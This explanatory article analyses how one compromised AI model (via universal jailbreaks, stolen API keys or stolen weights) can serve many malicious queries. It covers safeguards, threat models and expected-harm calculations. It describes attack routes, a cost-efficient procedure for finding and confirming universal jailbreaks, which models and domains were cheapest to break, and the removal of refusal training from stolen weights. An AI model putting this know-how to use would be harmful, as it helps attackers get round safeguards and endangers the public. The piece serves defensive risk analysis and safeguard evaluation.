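# Risk concentration when a single compromised AI model serves many malicious queries

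## What a compromised model is and why one break can be reused

A compromised AI model is one that an attacker can use in ways its owner did not intend. The attacker may have found wording that gets past the model's safeguards, may be using someone else's account, or may have a copy of the model. Achieving such a break can be slow and expensive, but reusing it usually isn't, because the same method can produce thousands of harmful answers and the attacker can share it with other people. Risk concentration here means that many possible harms depend on one failure.

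The attacker here is a person or a group of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with over 100 expert contributors, separates malicious use, where someone uses a system to cause harm on purpose, from malfunctions. Malfunctions include loss of control, where an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control. Only malicious use is the subject here, so a compromised model need not have aims of its own and can cause harm by carrying out the attacker's requests.

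### How a hosted model answers a request

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and for the largest models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a very large set of weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model on an input is called inference.

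Most users never handle a model's weights directly. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a stack of layers. The provider keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Each request first reaches a gateway, which checks who is calling, limits how fast requests can come in, applies the provider's content policy and counts tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for billing. Behind the gateway, a serving engine groups requests from many customers and runs them together on the same chips.

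A caller usually identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string that belongs to an account. The gateway can check whether a key is valid but not who is using it. The account holder is often not the person making the request, because developers serve their products' users through one account and resellers relay traffic for customers the provider doesn't know. A single account may therefore carry requests from thousands of people, and one person may also use ten accounts.

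All these customers use the same model. A provider may run many copies of it, but the copies share the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one will generally defeat the rest.

### The safeguards in between

One safeguard is trained into the model's weights. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and train it on known attacks so that it learns to decline those too. Researchers call this second step adversarial training. One weakness, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new failures, so developers have to keep catching up.

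Classifiers are models, separate from the main model's weights, that read the traffic and judge whether it is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a pair of them at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One reads each incoming prompt. The other scores the answer token by token as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. In an automated test on chemical-weapons questions, using jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, the guarded system refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Most of the protection in that test therefore lay outside the weights, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

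A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attacks had beaten this design. Some of the attacks drew out answers that a classifier labelled harmless when it processed them without the question. Their newer system classifies the question and answer together. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The researchers acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust.

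Account enforcement applies to customers regardless of what they type. Providers watch how accounts behave and cut off those that look malicious, but how much they know about the person behind an account varies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI companies document for models in use, lists identity checks among the practices that OpenAI recommends to developers but does not enforce.

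### Three ways to compromise a model

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a way of building prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. Despite the name, a universal jailbreak for chemistry may fail on hacking requests. Researchers also use different criteria for the term. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of frontier models by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains. Sharma and colleagues asked their testers to get the model to answer a fixed list of ten questions. The meaning of a report that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore depends on the criterion they used.

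A universal jailbreak can make a model less capable as well as removing its safeguards, so Sharma and colleagues slightly overstate the attacker's gain when they write that such jailbreaks in effect convert a model into a variant without any safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had troubled the older classifiers. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, though they think someone will likely find a jailbreak that does less damage.

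An attacker who has only a jailbreak still uses the model as a customer. Each request passes through the provider's systems, comes from an account that the provider can close, and costs the normal price. The provider can also patch the jailbreak, although the patch may be narrow. Timm and colleagues took their test attacks from public sources but mostly rewrote them, because providers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks and the same mechanism carries over to a new wording.

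Stealing access to a model does not change the model itself. The thief takes an API key or the credentials for a company's cloud account and sends requests in the victim's name, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims who faced fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, and underground markets that target credentials for AI models. Thieves also use stolen access to set up proxy services, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A proxy lets other people send requests through the same stolen account, so one theft can supply many users.

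Refusal training and classifiers still work against the thief just as they would against the customer. Account enforcement is less effective, because the provider sees an established customer with a valid key. Once the victim or the provider notices the misuse, either can simply revoke the key. How much the thief gets depends heavily on the containment time, which runs from the first misuse until the key is revoked.

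Stealing the weights means copying the model itself. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) distinguishes this from distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In the paper's weight-theft scenario, the attacker has already broken into the server that runs the model and must move a very large amount of data out over the network undetected.

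If the thief succeeds, their requests never pass through the provider's gateway, classifiers or account records. The only safeguard left in the copy is its refusal training, which is easy to remove. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on research which found that further training on relatively few examples can strip such safeguards while the model keeps its full capabilities. The thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's own attacks on frontier models, Xander Davies said that some hosted models had become much harder to break, but that he had seen much less progress where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

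The owner also cannot take back a stolen copy. The evidence for this comes from models whose developers published the weights on purpose. Hosting sites can delete such a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights still has a working copy. Fewer people may have a stolen model than a published one, but the owner has no good way to find out how many do.

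| Route | What the attacker gains | Who pays for the computing | Safeguards that remain | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | Answers to most harmful requests in a domain, sometimes of lower quality | The attacker, at the provider's normal price | Rate limits, usage monitoring, account closure | Partly. The provider can patch the attack and close accounts, but reworded versions may still work |
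| Stolen access | Use of the model in the victim's name | The victim | Refusal training, classifiers and rate limits; account checks are weaker | Yes, by revoking the key, though not the answers already given |
| Stolen weights | The model itself, open to modification | The attacker, who needs suitable hardware | Refusal training, until the attacker removes it | No |

Attackers can combine these. An attacker who sends a jailbreak through a stolen key gets past both the model's refusals and the identity check, and the queries are billed to the key's owner and made in their name. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and Zhou and colleagues count customers who use this service to remove the model's safety training as a class of attacker. This case is borderline, but for the model's owner it is closer to a jailbreak than to a theft, because the weights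 stay on the provider's servers and the provider can withdraw the altered version.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and reuse

Suppose a coffee machine costs $300 and each cup uses 30 cents' worth of coffee. The $300 is a fixed cost, which the buyer pays once however many cups the machine makes. The 30 cents is the marginal cost, the cost of one more cup. The average cost per cup, including the machine, is $3.30 after 100 cups and 60 cents after 1,000. When an office shares the machine, the cups add up faster, but everyone goes without coffee if it breaks.

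The fixed cost of a compromised model is the money and effort needed to find the jailbreak, steal the key or copy the weights. The marginal cost of each further malicious task is the API fee (unless the key is stolen) or the hardware time, plus the attacker's effort in asking the question and using the answer.

A jailbreak that works on a single request gives the attacker one answer, so a thousand harmful answers take a thousand searches. Blocking one of those attacks would not stop the other 999, and missing one lets through only one answer. Such jailbreaks may be numerous and can still do harm, but the risk is spread across them. With a reusable jailbreak, one search can produce all thousand answers, and a provider that finds and fixes the flaw stops all the answers still to come. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle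 images and sound as well as text, ranks reusable "master keys" as the stronger threat for much the same reason: attackers can use them repeatedly with very little adaptation.

Reuse also makes larger projects feasible. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs help with a lot of them. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person gains significantly only if the model's answers are detailed and reliable, since a novice cannot check them, and if the model helps with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. A single successful answer therefore does not get a novice very far. Davies similarly distinguishes getting a model to say something toxic once from having a method for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of it.

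In automated attacks, finding a jailbreak can take far more work than reusing it. Timm and colleagues did not test methods that refine an attack by repeatedly querying the target, because running such a search for every attack and every request in their experiment would have cost too much. Yet some of these searches produce a short piece of text that works on many other requests. Once one attacker has found that text, it can spread to many others, who can copy it with almost no effort instead of repeating the search.

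Some breaks are more reusable than others. Among the universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found, those made by combining known techniques at random tended to work in only one of five domains, while far more of the combinations made by an experienced tester worked in three or more. A jailbreak that works in more domains or lasts longer spreads the initial effort of finding it over more malicious tasks. One that works in five domains for an afternoon may serve fewer malicious tasks than one that works in a single domain for a year.

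## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how they would do it and what harm would follow. When one break can serve many malicious queries, the threat model also has to cover how far that break can spread. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers who test models for dangerous uses routinely fail to describe the attacker, or do so inconsistently, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhang wants developers to write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial.

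### Six fields

Six fields are enough for a threat model of a shared break: the attacker and their budget, the route, the harmful task, the number of queries the task needs, the scarce resource, and what ends the misuse.

An attacker's budget includes everything Zhang uses to profile an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An attacker can have plenty of one and little of another. A trained chemist, for example, may not know how to get past a classifier. The attacker's route (jailbreak, stolen access, stolen weights or some combination) determines which safeguards they still face.

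The harmful task should be an event in the world, such as a ransomware attack that locks a hospital out of its files. An answer from the model is only one input to it. The number of queries depends on how many useful answers the task needs and how many prompts the attacker has to send to get each one. The attacker may spread those prompts over several accounts, so the number per account can be much lower than the number per task.

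The scarce resource is whatever the attacker would run out of first. One way to find it is to ask what they would buy with another $10,000. A defence that takes away something the attacker has plenty of won't slow them down much. Misuse can end because one person stops or because the jailbreak stops working, and the analyst should give a time for each. Closing one user's account doesn't stop other people who have the same jailbreak.

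### RAND's attacker and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which are a common shorthand for describing the attacker. It also defines a security level to match each one.

| Capacity level | Roughly comparable to | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1 likely stops these attempts |
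| OC2 | One broadly capable professional with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, or capable groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 likely stops most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much better access | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops them |
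| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

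The defences get much more demanding at higher levels. SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere, and it does not cover insiders. At SL3 the developer sharply reduces the number of people who can reach the weights and needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight, and the weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

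On this scale, RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds with each method of attack, so repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If each operation independently had a 5% chance of reaching the weights, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten operations would succeed. States also develop ways into widely used software and keep them for later operations. The marginal cost of one more theft, which is the figure that belongs in the budget field, can therefore be far below what the state spent on the capability.

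RAND's June 2024 revision of the report only added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and extended an appendix on attack methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) made a larger change, extending the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It left the five capacity levels unchanged, renamed the original security levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A developer might secure its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2, so "SL4" alone is ambiguous in a recent document.

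None of these levels measures resistance to jailbreaks. RAND excluded misuse through a legitimate API, so a developer could meet SL5 and still offer the public a model vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

### Three cases

The same six fields give very different threat models for a lone user, a reseller and a state. The query counts below are illustrative.

| Field | Lone user with a jailbreak | Reseller of stolen keys | State with stolen weights |
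|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and budget | One novice with under $30,000 and a few months | A skilled hacker or small group, about OC2 | OC4 or OC5 |
| Route | Universal jailbreak, found or copied, through the user's own account | Stolen access, sometimes with a jailbreak added | Stolen weights, after further training to remove refusals |
| Harmful task | One chemical or biological weapon | Whatever the customers want | Espionage against many organisations over several years |
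| Queries per task | About 270 useful answers | From one to many thousands | Possibly millions |
| Scarce resource | The jailbreak, then the user's own time and skill | Working keys | A way to reach the weights, then chips and staff |
| What ends the misuse | A patch, a closed account, or the user giving up | Victims revoking keys faster than the reseller can replace them | Nothing the owner can do, though the copy becomes outdated |

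The lone user in this threat model is the novice defined in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In that paper, a project counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts in the paper's example judge that a novice gains nothing from answered requests beyond the first three each day. That limit comes to 270 answers over three months. If the provider patches the jailbreak in the second week, the novice has about 40 answers and most of the project still to do.

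The containment time determines how fast the reseller must steal keys. Suppose it needs ten working keys at a time to serve its customers. If each key lasts two days, it must steal five new ones a day, and if victims cut the average life of a key to one day, it must steal ten. Revoking any single key has little effect on the reseller. The reseller may have no harmful purpose beyond the fraud, in which case the serious harm comes from a few of its customers, who need their own threat model.

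Once the state has copied the weights, running the model costs little. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 per billion. Costs for today's models will differ, but a state that can pay for an OC4 operation can probably afford them. The state also needs to know the model's architecture (how the network is laid out), which it may be able to work out from the weights.

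### Making jailbreaks slow and costly

Developers who build misuse safeguards usually have a lone user in mind. They accept that someone will eventually get past the safeguards, and try to make this require more time or money than the attacker is willing to spend. Timm and colleagues measure this difficulty by the money an attacker should expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, while Clymer and colleagues mostly measure it in time.

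The hypothetical developer uses several methods to delay malicious users. It checks customers' identities so that banned users have trouble opening new accounts. It retrains the model and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend.

To find out how much time all this adds, the developer hires a red team, people who attack the system on its behalf, and gives them a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they got answered against the hours they spent on evasion. Bans would constantly interrupt this work, so the developer lets the testers keep their accounts and adds the time they would have lost to each ban, which a separate team estimates.

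With a universal jailbreak, an attacker spends nearly all the hours on the curve before getting the first answer, and someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum skips those hours. The developer's estimate therefore holds only while the jailbreak stays private. This is why Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release and to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would.

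### From attempts to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model can do it but argues that safeguards prevent misuse. Developers still relied largely on inability arguments in 2024, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A jailbreak doesn't weaken an inability argument, because the model lacks the dangerous capability, but it undermines a control argument, which depends on the safeguards working.

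Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case. Its central formula is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts, and D is the average harm from a success. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who works on the project for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is simply the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model available and again with no model available, and the difference is the harm that the model adds.

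A simplified example shows how safeguards affect the expected number of successful attacks. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and half the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90. With an unsafeguarded model, their chance of success would be 1% after 30 days and 5% after 90. The average is 3%, so the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year. Now suppose evading the safeguards adds 60 days, so the first 30 days' work takes 90. The attackers who continue for 90 days then have only a 1% chance of success, and those who stop after 30 have almost none. The average drops to about 0.5% and the expected number of successes to 0.1 a year. If everyone can copy a universal jailbreak, the added 60 days disappear and the expected number returns to 0.6.

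Clymer and colleagues simulated this sudden loss of safeguards. Risk takes time to rise because each attacker still has weeks of work to do. With their example settings, it took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and describe the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It may overstate the risk by assuming that the jailbroken model is fully capable, since Cunningham and colleagues found that some universal jailbreaks made a model much less accurate. It may also understate the risk by assuming that a public jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. If the news drew in more attackers, risk would cross the limit sooner.

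The argument also applies to only one of the three cases. The developer has to show that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices, and that nobody outside the company is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. Neither condition holds if a state has stolen the weights. Clymer and colleagues add that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because the provider would have no time to react.

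Researchers led by the nonprofit SaferAI made a similar calculation for hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. With 200 attackers making five attempts each, a 2% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. Because these quantities are multiplied, a 20% rise in each would more than double the expected harm.

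Murray and colleagues modeled nine attack scenarios, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage. They broke each attack into steps that must all succeed, so an attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI help raised each step to 90%, the attack would succeed 59% of the time. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts did so for all nine. With the AI systems available at the time, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

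The experts consulted by Murray and colleagues disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about chances of success. This makes a shared break harder to analyze, since sharing most directly changes the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers already have full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, so their figures describe the harm after a compromise. An analyst has to estimate separately how likely the compromise is and how many people it reaches.

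### Common errors

Counting successful prompts instead of completed tasks can misstate the risk in either direction. Suppose a provider finds 10,000 harmful answers in its records and the task needs 200. Those answers could have supported at most 50 completed tasks, and probably fewer, because some users will have given up partway. Reporting 10,000 harms would overstate the problem by a factor of at least 200. Counting prompts can also make a system look safer than it is. If a safeguard blocks 95% of harmful prompts, an attacker who can keep retrying needs on average 20 prompts per answer, or 4,000 for the whole task. A script can send that many in a day unless the provider notices and closes the account.

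Another error is to treat attackers as independent when they rely on the same jailbreak. Suppose there are 100 attackers and each has a 10% chance of getting a working jailbreak this year. On average ten will get one, whether they search separately or all depend on the same jailbreak. If they search separately, the chance that more than 20 get one is below 0.1%. If they all depend on the same jailbreak, there is a 10% chance that all 100 have it. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore get the average right but publish a range that omits the worst case. Clymer and colleagues assume independent attempts in their main formula and include a shared jailbreak only in a separate simulation.

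Leaving out resale usually makes the estimate too low. The reseller in the table may only want money, so an analyst who lists the reseller as the sole attacker could record no serious harm. If the reseller has 500 customers and 1% of them are planning something dangerous, there are five attackers to account for, and none of them needed the skill to steal a key. The analyst will also wrongly expect the harm to stop when the police arrest a customer or a victim revokes one key, although it will continue through other customers and other keys. Murray and colleagues include scenarios for both sides of a comparable market, one with an attacker who harvests login details and one with an attacker who buys them. However, they estimate the two separately, so a jump in the supply of stolen logins would not by itself raise the number of buyers in their results.

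## Estimating the cost of a reusable jailbreak

An attacker who wants a reusable jailbreak has to find a candidate that works and then check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues estimated what this would cost for four leading models: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. In tests that ended in July 2026, they ran 1,500 candidate jailbreaks built from 67 components. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 candidates, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500 by hand. The tests covered a tiny fraction of the more than 100 million possible combinations.

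### What counts as universal

FAR.AI's test set has 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half of the requests are technical questions whose answers are dangerous in themselves, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. To meet the 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks, an attack has to get useful answers to at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests. A jailbreak that worked on every openly harmful request but none of the technical ones would score 50% and fail.

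A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human labels on 89% of 600 examples. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts of jailbreaks are more likely too low than too high.

The misses matter most in biology, where the judge overlooked a third of real successes. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67%, below the threshold for counting as universal. The misses must be somewhat uneven, because ten biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 passed under the same judge. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11%.

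### From attempts to dollars

The cost estimate describes an attacker who is careful with money. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half of them. The survivors go through a longer test of about 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

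The price per attempt depends on the number of tokens used and the provider's API price. Suppose it is five cents, and one candidate in 50 would pass both tests, so the attacker tries 50 candidates on average. The first test takes 8 attempts per candidate, and the second takes another 95. If 10% of candidates pass the first test, the average is 17.5 attempts per candidate. The whole search takes 875 attempts on average and costs about $44.

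Timm and colleagues also estimated that an attacker who skips the short test and gives every candidate the full 103 requests would pay about five to eleven times as much.

Eight requests are too few to show that a jailbreak is reliable. One that really works half the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding on six or more out of eight, which would look like 75%. The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is only 75%, and an 80% chance of recognising one whose true rate is 85%. The number of requests needed is

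n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The 0.10 is the gap between the two rates. Telling 75% from 80% would take 441 requests, while telling 75% from 95% would take only 21, and the estimated cost rises and falls roughly in proportion.

A real attacker may not want this much proof. Someone who needs 270 answers for a project can start asking for them and will soon notice if the jailbreak keeps failing. An attacker who needs less certainty than a researcher could therefore avoid much of the confirmation cost.

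The last step corrects for near-duplicates, because ten working jailbreaks may be ten different ideas or one idea in ten slightly different forms. Timm and colleagues measure how many components each pair shares and calculate an effective number of distinct successes. The cost stays the same if all ten are different, but goes up tenfold if they are practically identical and count as one. In the example above, a correction factor of two would raise the $44 to $88.

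This correction is debatable, because an attacker who draws candidates at random from this pool will find one of ten working jailbreaks equally quickly whether or not they resemble each other. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which may not contain the one idea that works. It also matters to the provider, since a single patch could remove all ten near-duplicates.

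### What the four models cost to break

The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found (>$14,200) | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found (>$14,200) | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) |
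| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) | None found (>$14,200) |

FAR.AI's publicity used lower figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Calculated this way, Grok's cost in cyber was $24, compared with $206 in the table. The table gives a better estimate of the cost of a first jailbreak, because the simple average doesn't account for duplicates and spreads the spending over all the jailbreaks found, when an attacker may need only one.

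FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical results don't support this, because a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count towards the $58 figure, and none was universal in biology.

Filters outside the models may explain why the safeguards held up in biology. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Grok's API rejected more than 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Gemini's rejected nearly all of them. Neither API rejected any explosives or cyber requests. But such filters can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's API let through most of the chemical and explosives requests, and the researchers still found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in either domain.

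Expert guidance changed the counts far more than the ranking. Of the 500 candidates the tester assembled, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% in the random pool. Someone with this tester's experience could expect one of the first two or three attempts to work on either model. The dollar figures exclude both this expertise and the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they overestimate the cost for an expert who already has good tools and underestimate it for a beginner who has none.

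The expert's candidates also produced no universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert did best where random search had already done well, so Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise mostly improved attacks on known weak points and didn't uncover new ones. This is modest evidence about what a determined specialist would find, because there was only one tester, who had not tuned the candidates to any particular model.

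An attacker can also choose which model to attack, so for a task that any of the four models could help with, the relevant fixed cost is the lowest in the column. A strong safeguard on one model mainly leads attackers to choose another. Some attackers can buy access instead of finding a jailbreak themselves. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription service for cybercriminals that researchers found reselling jailbroken access to Grok.

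### Why $14,200 is a floor and not a price

When none of 1,000 random candidates works, the share of working candidates may be zero or very small. If the true share were 0.3%, the chance of drawing 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 0.3%, and that an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 333 candidates on average to find one that works. The $14,200 is the estimated cost of a search through 333 candidates.

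This minimum cost depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. After 2,000 failures in a row, it would have been twice as high, although the models would have been no safer. It is also the same in all twelve cells where nothing worked, so the table gives no reason to think that Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than Grok 4.5 in biology. The calculation sets a minimum only for the average cost, although Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend" at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

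The floor also applies only to attacks that the attacker doesn't adjust to the target. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

Even the finite dollar estimates are more useful for ranking the models than as prices. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak and Gemini the second cheapest in every setting tested, but Grok's median cost across the five domains ranged from about $120 to $925 depending on how the attacker screened candidates. Raising the success rate required for a jailbreak to count as "universal" lowered the estimates, partly because a higher rate takes fewer requests to confirm, even though a more reliable jailbreak would not be cheaper for a real attacker to obtain.

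### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures the same difficulty in working hours. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while the second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long. The team still found a universal jailbreak for every model it had tried.

The hours needed to break a model vary as much between domains and companies as over time. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Davies credits the improvement over time to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, Davies found that models' scores on a science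 benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

At an illustrative $200 an hour, the seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 floor. The comparison is loose because Davies was speaking about earlier models and his team had spent two years developing its methods, experience that a newcomer would also have to pay for. But the gap suggests that a skilled team could break a model for much less than a random search would cost, so an analyst shouldn't enter $14,200 as the attacker's minimum budget.

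FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard as new models came out, but it doesn't seem to have published dollar figures for models released since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, covers newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, the tracker put a single jailbreak attempt's chance of success on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which includes a test of whether models keep refusing under common attacks. Neither index measures cost. A 5.7% chance per attempt could mean that one jailbreak in eighteen works on every request, or that every jailbreak works on one request in eighteen. An attacker would have a reusable jailbreak only in the first case.

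More broadly, developers and governments have no agreed way to judge safeguards against biological misuse or compare them across models, which is why GovAI, a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks like the one that security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system would grade a jailbreak by how easy it is to use, how widely it works and how much capability it gives the attacker. FAR.AI's estimate gives little information about capability gain, because its judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct.

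### How capable a jailbroken model is

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. Checking whether weapons instructions are correct is difficult and dangerous, so the researchers used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They told or trained some models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, and for another model they reworded school maths problems to seem to be about bombs or drugs. They then jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

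The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken, counting only the questions it agreed to answer. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that got past refusals more often did not reliably have a higher or lower tax. The tax was also much the same for versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

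A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had been attacking real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the questions and kept the best result, as a sensible attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort.

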